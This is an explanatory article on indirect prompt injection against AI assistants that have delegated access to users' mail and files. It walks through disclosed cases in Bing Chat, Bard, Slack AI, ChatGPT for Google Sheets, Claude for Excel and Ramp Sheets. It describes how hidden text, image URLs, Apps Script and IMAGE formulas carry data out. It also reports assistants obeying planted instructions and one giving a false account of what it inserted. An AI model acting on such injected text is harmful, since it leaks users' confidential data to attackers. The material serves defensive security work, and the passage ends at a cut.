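# Data exfiltration through AI assistants with delegated access to a user's files

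## How an assistant gets access to a user's files, and why a file can direct it

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider. AI assistants that work inside a user's mail, documents and spreadsheets have created a new way to do this. The user gives the assistant permission to read those files. An attacker then puts instructions into something the assistant is likely to read, such as a shared document, an email or an imported spreadsheet. If the assistant follows them, it looks up other files the user can open and sends their contents to the attacker, who doesn't need to log in to the user's account.

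Since 2023, researchers have demonstrated such chains in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Slack and some smaller firms. The chains depend on two ordinary pieces of engineering: the permission system that lets programs act for users, and the way a language model takes in text.

### Delegated access

People once had to give a program their password if they wanted it to use their account at another service. Hardt (2012) lists the drawbacks in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard meant to replace this practice. The program had to store the password, it gained full access to the account, and the owner could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locked out every other program. Under OAuth, the program instead gets an access token, a string of characters that represents a specific permission for a limited time. In Hardt's example,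 a woman wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The server then issues the printing service its own token, so the service never receives her password.

Delegated access is permission a user gives a program to act on the user's account within stated limits. A scope is one named permission in that grant, such as permission to read all of the user's spreadsheets or only the open one.

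Before an outside company's AI assistant can access a user's Google account, its developer must register it with Google. The assistant then requests an access token and specifies the permissions it wants, called scopes. The user logs in and sees a consent screen that lists these permissions and asks whether to grant them. If the user grants at least one, Google's server returns a token and a list of the scopes it covers, and the assistant includes the token in its later requests for data. Access tokens expire, but an assistant that needs longer access can obtain a refresh token and use it to get new ones. The user's consent can therefore cover files the assistant opens much later, including files created after the user agreed.

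Each request then has to pass two checks. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* explains them through a user named Alice, who opens a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file store, with an outside program. OneDrive checks that Alice has the right to open the file, and it checks that the program holds the scope for reading her files. If either check fails, so does the request. A program with the scope still cannot open a colleague's private document through Alice, and a program without it cannot open even Alice's own. The definition of "effective permission" in Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* is the intersection of two sets:

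$$\text{effective permission} = \text{what the user may do} \,\cap\, \text{what the program may do}$$

Within that intersection, the program acts as the user. Google says that add-ons, which are programs that run inside applications such as Sheets or Docs, run as the "user at the keyboard", with that person's access to data unless their scopes are narrower. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, can reach the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user may open, but no others. That can be a large amount of material if the user has worked at the company for ten years.

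### One request, from the typed words to the screen

Suppose a supplier has shared a report with Alice, and she asks her assistant to summarise it. In Copilot and similar products, the request goes through roughly these stages.

1. The assistant's software collects material. Microsoft calls this grounding: Copilot queries Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's mail, chats and documents, and brings back relevant items that Alice may open. Microsoft lists web pages and attached files as further sources.
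2. The software assembles a single text out of the developer's standing instructions, Alice's sentence, the supplier's report and whatever else it retrieved. This text is the model's context.
3. The model continues the text. The continuation may be the summary, or it may be a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to search the mailbox, open another file or fetch a web page. The software carries out the call with Alice's delegated access, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. One question can take many rounds of this.
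4. The software processes the finished reply. Microsoft mentions further queries to Graph at this point, along with security, compliance and privacy reviews.
5. The application renders the answer, which means that it turns the assistant's text into what the screen shows, with headings, links and pictures.

The assistant should take direction from Alice's sentence and the developer's instructions, and treat the supplier's report only as material. But when the software assembles the context, it combines all three into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens," writes the software developer Simon Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes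 that the model has no separate categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

Developers can mark the supplier's text as data and train the model to give less weight to commands inside it. David C grants that marking makes attacks harder. But these measures add a distinction between data and commands that the underlying technology does not enforce.

### Indirect prompt injection

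Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content the assistant reads, so that it follows them as if the user had given them. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

Willison coined the broader term "prompt injection" in September 2022. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the attacker at that time was the user, who wanted a chatbot to ignore its developer's rules. In 2023, the attacker became a third party who writes a web page, document or email, and the user became the victim. Brodt and colleagues add that this indirect form scales well because one poisoned page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it.

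The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database cannot interpret the text as a command. David C warns against expecting the same for prompt injection, because language models do not separate data from instructions, and says the attack may never have a complete cure. Brodt and colleagues also object to the comparison, because damage from SQL injection mostly stays within the database, while an injected prompt can use whatever permissions and tools the application has.

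OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* makes a more hopeful comparison, classing the attack as social engineering, like phishing emails. OpenAI also reports that attacks on ChatGPT most often try to get the assistant to send secrets from a conversation to a third party, and that most of the attempts it knows of fail. OpenAI is describing its own product, and even if the report is accurate, it offers limited reassurance because an attacker can reword the instructions and try again. Willison makes this objection to filters that advertise a 95% detection rate, which he considers "very much a failing grade" in web security.

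### The confused deputy

Permission checks do not stop the attack either, for a reason that predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial computer system. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it the right to write there. The same directory held the company's billing file. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and a user who had learned the billing file's name supplied it. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had the right to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

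A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing authority that it legitimately holds. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler acted for two parties, held some authority from each, and had no way to keep the two sets of authority apart.

Alice's assistant is in a similar position. The supplier's report could contain hidden instructions to look up the company's salary spreadsheet. The supplier has no right to open that spreadsheet, so a request in its own name would fail, but the assistant would make the request with Alice's token. Alice may open the spreadsheet, and the assistant holds the scope for reading her files, so the request would pass both checks. Neither check covers who prompted the request. Microsoft says Copilot reaches only what the user may open. That limit stops Alice from using Copilot to read colleagues' files she may not open, but it doesn't stop the supplier's instructions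 from reaching files she may open.

Hardy's remedy was a mechanism called capabilities. Instead of typing a file name, the user would pass the compiler a reference that identifies the file and carries the user's authority to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no such reference to pass. The remedy works because a compiler's author knows, at each line of code, whose authority that line should use. A language model has no such lines, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable". The advice that follows is to use ordinary, non-AI controls to limit what the system can do, and to accept that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

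David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, once Alice's assistant had read the supplier's report, it could open only what the supplier could open. This would stop the theft, but it would also stop the assistant from comparing the report with Alice's private budget, which is the sort of job people want an assistant for.

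### Three conditions for a leak

Willison's essay attributes the danger to a combination of three features, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Communicating with the outside requires an outbound channel, which is any route by which data can leave, such as a loaded image, a clicked link, a formula, a script or a web request. The attacker can only give the assistant orders through untrusted content, and even if the assistant gathers the data, the attacker can't receive it without an outbound channel. OpenAI condenses the same idea into two things an attacker needs, a "source", which is a way to influence the system, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

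The features tend to come together. A connector links an assistant to an outside account, and a connector to a mailbox gives the assistant both private data and messages from strangers. Willison cites a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, that supplied all three features because it could read public issues, which anyone may file, access private repositories, and publish text through proposed code changes. Users can also bring all three features together by combining connectors from several makers, even if none of those makers supplied all three.

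Willison lists seventeen products and features affected between April 2023 and June 2025 and says that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the outbound channel. This channel is the easiest of the three to remove, since an office assistant is of little use if it can't read private data or other people's text. After such a fix, though, the assistant may follow injected instructions as readily as before.

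### How an image can carry data away

The first part of a web address names the computer to contact, and the rest specifies what it should return. The second part can hold almost any text. For example, the address of a search engine's results page can contain the search terms. The computer can log the addresses that browsers request from it, so whoever runs it can receive a message through the address alone.

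A browser can send stolen text to an attacker automatically when it loads an image. Chat assistants commonly write in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the application converts into a web page. To show an image, the browser must fetch it from its address. An injected instruction can therefore make the assistant include an image whose address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen text. The browser requests the image, and so sends the text, as soon as it displays the answer. The image can be a single pixel, too small to notice.

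This is a zero-click attack, which needs no action from the victim beyond normal use. An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but the victim has to click it, which makes the attack one-click. However, Slack and Discord fetch links in a conversation to show a preview, and Willison (2024) points out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that this fetch can leak the data in a link before anybody clicks.

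### The first demonstrations, 2023 to 2024

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on three kinds of system. The first was a mock assistant built on OpenAI's models, with tools to search, fetch web addresses, handle email, read an address book and store notes. The second was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The third was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text on that page could steer Bing Chat even when it was invisible to human readers.

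In one test, the hidden text instructed Bing Chat to learn the user's real name. The assistant chatted about the user's work as a journalist, picked up a name, and then urged the user to follow a link that encoded it. Greshake and colleagues had specified the goal but not how to reach it. They also found that Bing Chat blocked certain requests when a user typed them but not when they came from a page. In the mock system, an injected email caused the assistant to forward the same email to the user's contacts. Other injections made Bing Chat give false summaries, a harm that needs no outbound channel. The study gives worked examples but no success rates, and its attacks on GitHub Copilot were much less effective in larger programs.

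*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) credits Roman Samoilenko with showing in April 2023 that images in ChatGPT's answers could leak the conversation. The victim first had to paste in text copied from the attacker's site. OpenAI began to mitigate the flaw in December 2023.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated an attack that did not require the user to paste anything. In his post *Bing Chat*, malicious text on a web page took control of the assistant, which behaved normally for two turns and then displayed an image whose address contained a summary of the page and the conversation, including a secret from further down the page. An attacker could have placed the text in a user comment or an advertisement. Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it, at least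 partly with a content security policy, a web page's list of the sites from which the browser may load content. Anthropic's Claude had the same weakness. According to his post *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Anthropic responded that July by showing images only after the user clicked.

In 2023 Google exposed people's stored files to the attack by connecting its chatbot Bard to Gmail, Docs and Drive. Anyone can share a Google document with a stranger who hasn't asked for it. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes a shared document that made Bard put the opening words of the user's conversation into an image address. Google already had a content security policy, but Rehberger found a way around it. He reported the chain on 19 September, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. The policy had not changed and images still appeared, so Rehberger guessed that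 Google now filtered data out of the addresses. The demonstration took only chat history, but Bard could also read the user's mail and files. Willison (2023), in his own *Hacking Google Bard*, considered an attack of this kind inevitable once a system combined private data with untrusted input.

In the Slack AI case of August 2024, private data and an attacker's instructions entered the same context without any outside document. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by PromptArmor, a firm that sells monitoring of AI products, describes the attack. A developer keeps an API key, a password for software, in a private channel. An attacker who belongs to the same workspace but not to that channel posts instructions in a public channel with no other members. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search retrieves both messages. Slack AI answers with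 a false error message and a link whose address contains the key, and clicking the link sends the key to the attacker. The answer cites only the developer's private channel, so the citation does not reveal the attacker's message.

Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient and replied that every member can search public channels by design. The reply was correct about the attacker's message but did not address the theft of the key. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack patched the flaw the same day. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific", noted that the attacker would need an account in the workspace, and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. PromptArmor had also warned that Slack AI's new ability to read uploaded files could allow attacks by people without an account, though it had not tested this.

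Reports of such attacks have continued. Willison's running record includes a July 2026 case in which Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through its web-reading tool. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

### Four questions for every case

The products and the tricks differ a good deal, but four questions make the cases comparable.

- Where did the instruction enter? This determines who can mount the attack: anyone able to send an email, say, or only a member of the same workspace.
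- What could the assistant reach at that moment? The answer sets the upper limit of the loss, which may be far more than a researcher chose to take in a demonstration.
- How did the data leave? On this depends whether the victim had to click or approve anything, and whether there was anything to notice.
- What did the fix remove? A vendor may have closed one route out, cut back the assistant's access or put a click in the way, and each of these leaves different attacks possible.

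## How ChatGPT for Google Sheets leaked twelve workbooks from one imported sheet

In April 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Google Sheets, an add-on that opens the assistant in a sidebar beside the spreadsheet. Users can ask it to build a budget, explain a formula or update a table. They can also let it use their ChatGPT connectors. The add-on's Google Workspace Marketplace listing gives Gmail, Stripe and SharePoint as examples.

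A month later, PromptArmor, the firm that had reported the Slack AI flaw, showed that hidden text in one imported sheet could make the add-on send twelve of a user's workbooks to an outsider. The attack also bypassed the setting meant to give users control over ChatGPT's edits. Users had downloaded the add-on more than 185,000 times by then, according to PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*. The report describes a demonstration and mentions no thefts from real users.

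### From the financial model to the attacker's server

In the demonstration, the victim is working on an internal financial model and imports an outside data set for it. The attacker has put instructions in the imported sheet in white text, so their cells look empty, but ChatGPT still reads them.

An attacker therefore only has to get text into a sheet that someone at the victim's company will use, and needs no account there. PromptArmor's overview of such risks, *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, lists the usual ways this happens. People copy market data and industry benchmarks from websites. They export tables from sales or recruitment software where customers and job candidates have filled in free-text fields. Some companies automatically turn incoming emails into spreadsheet rows. With this add-on, text that arrives through a ChatGPT connector would also work.

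The user then asks ChatGPT to help fit the imported data into the financial model. ChatGPT reads the imported sheet, follows the hidden instructions and runs a script that the attacker controls. Scripts in Google Sheets use Apps Script, Google's language for automating its office programs. They run with the user's identity, and some can contact outside services. The attacker's script has whatever permissions the user granted the add-on. It reads the financial model and sends it to the attacker's server. PromptArmor shows the stolen figures in that server's log.

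PromptArmor calls the script external and attacker-controlled, while OpenAI later referred to the model's ability to generate Apps Script code. Both descriptions could be accurate if ChatGPT wrote some code that loaded the attacker's, but neither company explains the mechanism.

### What a script adds to an attack

In the Bard and Slack AI cases, the model had to find the secret, copy it correctly and write it into the address of an image or link. It could fail at any of these steps, and an address can hold only a limited amount of text. In the Sheets attack, the model only had to make the mistake of starting the script. The script was an ordinary program, so it could copy whole sheets without leaving anything out or refusing partway through.

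The script also bypassed the defences that vendors had built against data leaks through images. A content security policy restricts what the browser loads, but Apps Script runs on Google's servers. Filtering image addresses and requiring a click to show images affect only the assistant's answer, and the stolen data never appeared in an answer. For the attacker, a script is a better way to send data out than an image in nearly every respect, except that the assistant must have a way to run code.

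Spreadsheets had a similar problem with macros, small programs stored inside the file, which spread viruses for years. Software makers responded by blocking macros in files from the internet and disabling unsigned add-ins. PromptArmor points out that these controls look for code, whereas a prompt injection is plain text in a cell. In the ChatGPT case, the imported sheet needed no macro that a scanner could find. The attacker's code ran only because the assistant, which the user had installed and trusted, acted on the text.

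### How one workbook led to the others

The financial model contained a link to a budgeting workbook. The script found that link in the data it had just stolen, opened the workbook and sent that out too. It then searched each newly stolen workbook for links and stole the linked files in the same way, until it had taken twelve workbooks.

If $W_0$ contains only the workbook the user has open, each round of this procedure enlarges the set of stolen workbooks:

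$$W_{n+1} = W_n \cup \{\text{workbooks linked from } W_n \text{ that the script can open}\}$$

The procedure ends when a round adds nothing new. The script uses the links to locate files, but it can open only those that the user's and the add-on's permissions allow. The attacker didn't need to know any file names because the victim's own workbooks contained the files' addresses, whereas the user in Hardy's compiler story had to learn the name of the billing file before he could overwrite it.

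The links also lead the script to useful material, because people link a spreadsheet to the files that feed it or depend on it. A script that starts from a financial model is likely to reach budgets and forecasts before holiday schedules. How much a company loses depends on how its employees have connected their files. A workbook that nothing links to would escape this method, even if the user could open it. PromptArmor says in its summary that the attack affects workbooks "across the victim's account". That is true of the twelve stolen workbooks, but the demonstration does not establish that the attack could reach every file in an account.

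According to its Marketplace listing in April, before the disclosure, the add-on could view and manage only spreadsheets in which it "has been installed". PromptArmor does not explain how the script accessed twelve workbooks under that limit.

### Why switching off automatic edits did not help

The attack succeeded even with "Apply edits automatically" switched off. This setting in the add-on determines when ChatGPT must show an approval prompt, a request that the user confirm an action before the assistant takes it. Someone who switches it off would reasonably expect ChatGPT to ask before doing anything important. OpenAI's product page, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, encourages this expectation because it says that ChatGPT "asks for permission before making changes".

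The add-on's setting for edits probably did not apply to the script because copying a workbook to another computer does not change the workbook. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, made this point about the report and asked why running a script with access to files and the internet did not need its own permission. It should have, because such a script can do far more harm than the cell edits that required approval.

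The setting may not have covered all edits either. PromptArmor says the same injection could cause attacker-controlled changes to the workbook. This suggests that the approval prompt applied only to edits made through ChatGPT's own editing function, and that a script could change cells without triggering it.

OpenAI's product page also says that approvals let users "verify each step and revert edits if needed". Reverting edits can repair a damaged budget, but it can't delete a copy on somebody else's server, so a check against theft has to come before the script runs.

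An approval check for scripts would be hard to design well. To decide sensibly, the user would need to know which files the script would read and where it would send them, but the add-on cannot state this in advance if the script gets its instructions from outside. How often the add-on asks also matters. According to PromptArmor's overview, it asked for approval of edits once per session and applied the answer to later edits. If it had handled scripts the same way, a user who approved a harmless script would also have approved the attacker's later in that session.

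### Why the stop button did not stop the script

A user who noticed something odd could click "stop" in the ChatGPT sidebar, but a script that had already started would still run to the end. Neither PromptArmor nor OpenAI gives the cause, but it is probably the way Google builds add-ons, as described in Google's *Dialogs and sidebars for Editor add-on*. The sidebar is a web page in the user's browser, while the script runs separately on Google's servers. The page can start a function on the server without waiting for it to finish. A stop button on that page can prevent ChatGPT from taking its next step, but it won't stop a script already running on the server unless the add-on's developer has built a way to cancel it.

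Google's built-in alert and prompt boxes pause a script until the user responds. An attacker has no reason to include one in a malicious script, so the add-on would have to show one before running any code that the model had written or fetched.

### The fake sidebar and the pop-up

The attacker's script could also open overlays, which are windows or sidebars that appear on top of the real interface and can imitate it. PromptArmor built two such overlays.

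The attacker can cover ChatGPT's sidebar with a fake one that shows a website under the attacker's control. The fake sidebar looks like ChatGPT and has a working chatbot behind it. It can also run scripts that edit the sheet, so a user who asks for a new column can get one and go on working. The attacker receives every prompt the user types, which may include information that isn't in any file, such as the reason for a pessimistic forecast. The attacker also controls how the chatbot behaves and could make it give bad advice. The sidebar could ask the user to "reconnect" a connector, which would extend the attack to another service, or display a fake OpenAI login page to collect the user's password.

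The other overlay is a modal pop-up window that shows an outside site and asks for login details. The user cannot work in the spreadsheet while it is open, so filling in the login form may look like the quickest way to get back to work. But the pop-up collects only what the user enters in that window, whereas the fake sidebar can collect messages for as long as the user keeps typing them there.

The workbook theft was a zero-click attack, whereas the overlays work only if the victim types something. But the overlays can give the attacker access to whole accounts, and a stolen password may keep working long after the script has finished.

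Users would struggle to spot either overlay, because Google's design for add-ons gives them little to compare. According to Google, developers can design the contents of sidebars and dialogs freely, with the same tools they use for web pages. The code that opens the window also sets its title. All add-on sidebars are 300 pixels wide and appear on the right of the editor, so a fake one automatically has the correct size and position. An add-on can show only one sidebar or dialog at a time, so a sidebar opened with the add-on's permissions would replace the real one, and the user would never see the two together.

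Checking the web address before entering a password, the usual advice against phishing, does not help here because the overlay is part of the spreadsheet's page and the browser still shows Google's genuine address. A login request would not seem strange, because the add-on's listing on the Google Workspace Marketplace tells new users to expect a sidebar on the right "where you can login with your ChatGPT account".

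An add-on needs a permission to display any interface it constructs, and the Marketplace listing discloses that permission. One Hacker News commenter called it "insane" for an add-on to have this power without a very alarming permission. But an add-on needs the same permission to show its ordinary sidebar, so users have to accept it to use the product at all.

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* warns administrators about this kind of deception in apps that run inside ChatGPT, describing "misleading widget UIs that could encourage unsafe user actions". OpenAI requires those apps to identify their developer clearly and restricts their network access by default. These rules did not protect users of ChatGPT for Google Sheets, which runs inside Google's interface, and PromptArmor's overlays could load an outside site.

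### Whether the user had authorised the script

In its summary, PromptArmor says the user asked for help integrating the imported data. A Hacker News commenter noted that in the actual request, the user also told ChatGPT to "follow the step-by-step workflow in the comp sheet" and update the spreadsheet model with its data. The commenter concluded that "it is the user, not the model that is being manipulated".

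This objection deserves an answer because the summary leaves out that the user wanted ChatGPT to follow steps someone else had written. In a typical indirect prompt injection, the user asks for a summary or a comparison and never mentions any instructions in the file. If the script was one of the steps the user wanted followed, then perhaps ChatGPT did as it was told.

But the purpose of the request was to update the financial model. Suppose an accountant tells a junior colleague to complete a supplier's template by following the steps in it. The colleague can copy figures, convert currencies and fill in the totals without asking. If one of the steps is to send the company's accounts to the supplier, the colleague should go back and ask, since that has nothing to do with completing the template. Similarly, sending the financial model to an unknown server does not help to update it, and neither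 does opening and sending eleven more workbooks.

The white text further weakens the objection that the user consented. A person who asks an assistant to follow a visible workflow has arguably accepted its steps, but the attacker had hidden these from view. The attack also worked on users who had switched off automatic edits. Someone who wants to approve changes to a single cell is unlikely to have agreed, by mentioning a workflow, to let a stranger copy their files.

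If the attacker had written the step in black and the user had failed to read it, the user would share some of the blame for carelessness, but the attacker would still have no right to the company's budgets. A user who asks an assistant to follow a procedure lets whoever wrote it decide how the assistant does the job, but doesn't let them set a different job or draw on the user's other files to do it. An assistant could respect this difference by following an imported workflow within the workbook the user has named, and by asking the user before it runs code, opens another file or contacts an outside address. A program can enforce those three conditions without judging whether a sentence in a cell is malicious.

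The objection is stronger as a criticism of the evidence. Asking a model to follow the steps in a sheet probably makes it more willing to obey other instructions in it. PromptArmor reports one successful attack chain and no success rate, so we don't know how often the attack would have worked if the user had asked only for a chart. Still, the request was a normal one. PromptArmor's overview lists suppliers' templates and due-diligence questionnaires among the common sources of untrusted text, and people who receive such documents often want help with the instructions in them.

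### The disclosure and OpenAI's fix

PromptArmor emailed its findings to OpenAI on 8 May 2026. An automated reply the same day confirmed the intended channel for reports, and PromptArmor answered that it preferred email. It wrote again on 12 and 18 May but got no reply. According to its timeline, it disclosed the flaw publicly on 25 May, 17 days after its first message. Researchers commonly give vendors 90 days, and the shorter wait meant that the details became public while the flaw was still open.

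PromptArmor defends the decision by pointing to OpenAI's silence and to documentation that did not tell users the model could run scripts with their permissions or that outside text could manipulate it. The April listing supports the complaint about documentation. It advised users to monitor changes closely "to avoid unintended edits" and said that ChatGPT could take actions "within your spreadsheet". A careful reader would have known to watch for altered cells but had no reason to worry about other workbooks. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors and benefits from such publicity, but OpenAI did not dispute any of its findings.

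On 31 May, Max, a member of OpenAI's security team, replied in the Hacker News discussion that the report had "slipped through a crack in our disclosure pipeline". Max said OpenAI had stopped the model from writing Apps Script code and expected this to remove the danger to users. The company was also re-examining how the add-on interacts with Google's interfaces and its sandboxing (running code in a confined environment to limit the damage it can do). It promised to review similar functions in its other products.

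OpenAI could instead have trained the model to recognise hidden instructions more reliably. Others in the same discussion disagreed about how much training can help. One compared the problem to random memory errors, which are so rare that most programmers can ignore them, and suggested that injection might become equally rare. Another replied that Rowhammer, a technique for causing memory errors on purpose, was a better comparison. The reply is more convincing, because a low error rate is reassuring only when errors happen by chance.

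Removing the ability to write scripts avoids this difficulty, because the model can't write one however persuasive the hidden text is. The fix should also stop everything in PromptArmor's report, since the theft of the first workbook, the search for links and both overlays all depended on the script. However, users can no longer have ChatGPT write automations for their spreadsheets in this way. The assessment that the risk is gone comes from OpenAI itself.

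Like earlier fixes that closed an outbound channel, this one may not stop ChatGPT from following instructions in an imported sheet with its remaining tools. For example, it can still write formulas, and formulas had already leaked data from two other spreadsheet assistants.

### The add-on since the fix

A help page from July 2026, also titled *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, describes the add-on after the repair. It says that macros and similar features "may not be fully supported" and advises users to check formulas, citations and changed cells before relying on them. It doesn't mention Apps Script or prompt injection, so the documentation gap that PromptArmor complained of was still there two months later.

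The same page sets a condition for some connectors, which OpenAI calls apps. Tools meant for the spreadsheet add-ons should be labeled read-only and non-destructive, and tools without a label may not appear. This reduces the damage that an injected instruction could do in a connected service. Like the edit setting, though, it restricts only what the assistant can change. A read-only connector to a mailbox still lets the assistant read private messages and still brings in text from strangers.

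Companies that consider the remaining risk too high can disable the add-on for their staff. OpenAI provides a single switch for both Excel and Google Sheets.

OpenAI has meanwhile given its products other ways to access the same kinds of file. In Excel, its coding agent, Codex, can work on an open workbook and use code and local files that the user provides. ChatGPT's Google Drive connector, which is separate from the add-on, includes actions on Docs, Sheets and Slides, and in August OpenAI advised administrators to review the actions and scopes they had approved for it. No one has reported that the add-on's flaw affects either product. But each has its own permissions and way of running actions, so fixing the add-on does not ensure that they are safe.

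OpenAI updated the add-on's Google Workspace Marketplace listing on 31 May, the day it replied on Hacker News, dropping the beta label and extending the add-on to people on ChatGPT's free plan. The listing showed more than 205,000 installations on 2 June. By 25 November it showed more than 3 million, about sixteen times the number in PromptArmor's report, so the great majority of installations came after OpenAI had removed script-writing.

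## How formulas sent data out of Claude for Excel and Ramp Sheets

Before reporting the flaw in ChatGPT for Google Sheets, PromptArmor found leaks through formulas in two other products, Claude for Excel in November 2025 and Ramp's Sheets AI in February 2026. In both cases, the assistant only had to write a formula into a cell, and the spreadsheet program then sent the data.

### Formulas that contact a web server

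Most formulas use only values from the workbook, but a few take a web address and fetch whatever is there. According to Microsoft's *WEBSERVICE function*, Excel's WEBSERVICE returns data from a service on the internet or on a company's internal network. In both Excel and Google Sheets, IMAGE places a picture from a web address in a cell. Google Sheets also has IMPORTDATA, IMPORTHTML, IMPORTXML and IMPORTFEED, which bring in outside files, tables and feeds. HYPERLINK is less dangerous because someone has to click the link it creates.

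People use these functions to fetch exchange rates, product photos and public statistics. But as with images in a chat answer, the web address a function requests can carry figures from the workbook to whoever runs the server.

An assistant that can write formulas can therefore send data out even if its developer gave it no browsing tool. The spreadsheet program makes the request, so restricting the assistant's network access would not stop it. By default, functions in Google Sheets can send data to or fetch it from any address, as Google explains in *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets*. The formula also stays in the sheet after the conversation ends. According to Google's *Learn more about Import functions*, three of the import functions check for updates every hour while the document is open, so a malicious formula that uses one of them could keep contacting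 its server.

### CellShock: the leak from Claude for Excel

Claude for Excel is an add-on that reads the open workbook, answers questions about it and edits its cells. When Anthropic released a limited beta in October 2025, it already knew formulas could leak data. It reported in its help page, *Claude for Excel*, that its tests had found "edge scenarios" in which formulas passed sensitive information to an attacker. It told users to open only trusted spreadsheets with the add-on.

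The demonstration in PromptArmor's *CellShock*, dated 18 November, begins with a user building a confidential financial model. The user copies industry growth figures from an external source into a separate sheet of the same workbook. The copied cells include an attacker's instructions in blue text on a blue background. The user then asks Claude to summarise the model against the industry data and create a visualization.

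The hidden text passed the attacker's server off as a charting tool. Claude summarised the confidential figures, put the summary into an address on that server and asked for permission to edit the workbook. The approval prompt was labelled "Add visualization", with the explanation that Claude wanted to "set a cell range". Both descriptions were accurate, and the label matched the user's request. But the prompt showed neither the formula nor the address, so even a careful user could not have told this edit from a harmless chart. Once the user approved, Claude inserted an IMAGE formula containing the address. Excel then requested the picture from the attacker's server, which logged the revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins in the address.

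The picture was a single white pixel, although Claude told the user that it had inserted a professional financial dashboard. In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the picture had loaded, mistook the blank for an error and replaced the malicious formula with an ordinary Excel chart. The user got the chart they wanted, but Excel had already sent the request.

Excel has its own defence against such leaks. Microsoft's *Block or unblock external content in Office documents* explains that Office blocks external content by default because a picture in a workbook can be used to send information back to whoever sent the file. But PromptArmor saw no warning, because its user had created the workbook on their own computer. Excel also gives no warning for files the user has marked as trusted, or after the user has allowed external content. These rules make sense when a stranger sends a workbook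 that already contains the dangerous formula, but in CellShock the workbook belonged to the victim, and an assistant the victim had installed wrote the formula.

Anthropic had changed the add-on by 24 November, when PromptArmor tested the public beta. Before inserting a formula that could contact an outside server, Claude now displayed a red warning that included the formula. Anthropic had also made the newer Claude Opus 4.5 the default model, and PromptArmor found it considerably more resistant to injection. Users could still choose Sonnet 4.5, the model in the original demonstration, and the injection still worked on it.

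The warning had two weaknesses in this test. It did not always appear, so PromptArmor suspected that a language model was deciding when to show it. If so, an ordinary program that checked each formula against a list of risky functions would be more reliable. The warning also did not always show everything the formula would send. PromptArmor mentioned neither weakness when it described Anthropic's fix again in 2026, so it is unclear whether they remain.

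Anthropic still tells users to avoid spreadsheets from outside sources. The June 2026 version of its help page, *Use Claude for Excel*, lists vendor files and data imports among its examples. But the same page suggests asking Claude to fit imported data to the user's own format, or to copy line items from a PDF invoice. Invoices usually come from other companies, so a user who took the warning literally would have to give up some of the tasks Anthropic recommends.

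### Ramp's Sheets AI

Ramp sells company cards and software for managing expenses. It also offers Ramp Sheets, a spreadsheet editor with an AI agent that searches the web and writes formulas. Ramp introduced the editor as an experiment from a small team.

The attack in PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* (2026) closely resembles CellShock. A user with a confidential financial model imports industry statistics into another tab, and the imported data contains hidden instructions, this time in white text on a white background. The user asks the agent to compare the model with the statistics. The agent inserts an IMAGE formula with confidential figures in its URL, which sends the figures to the attacker's server.

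Ramp's tool never asked for approval. The user could have noticed an odd new cell afterwards, but by then the data was gone.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026 and wrote again on 27 February and 13 March. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and blamed the delay on a transition between disclosure programmes. On 16 March, Ramp said it had fixed the flaw that day. PromptArmor published its findings on 29 April, about six weeks after the fix, according to AI Productivity's *Ramp's AI Spreadsheet Feature Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your Financial Data*.

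In its reply, Ramp did not specify what it had changed. On its product page in November 2026, Ramp promised not to train models on users' data and not to store spreadsheets after a session ends. These promises cover Ramp's own handling of the data, but a customer can't learn from them whether the agent can still write formulas that contact outside servers, or whether it now asks first.

Both findings are credible despite PromptArmor's commercial interest, because Ramp confirmed that it had fixed a problem and Anthropic had warned before CellShock that formulas could leak data. But PromptArmor gives no success rate for either attack and reports no thefts from real users.

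### How far the attacks reached

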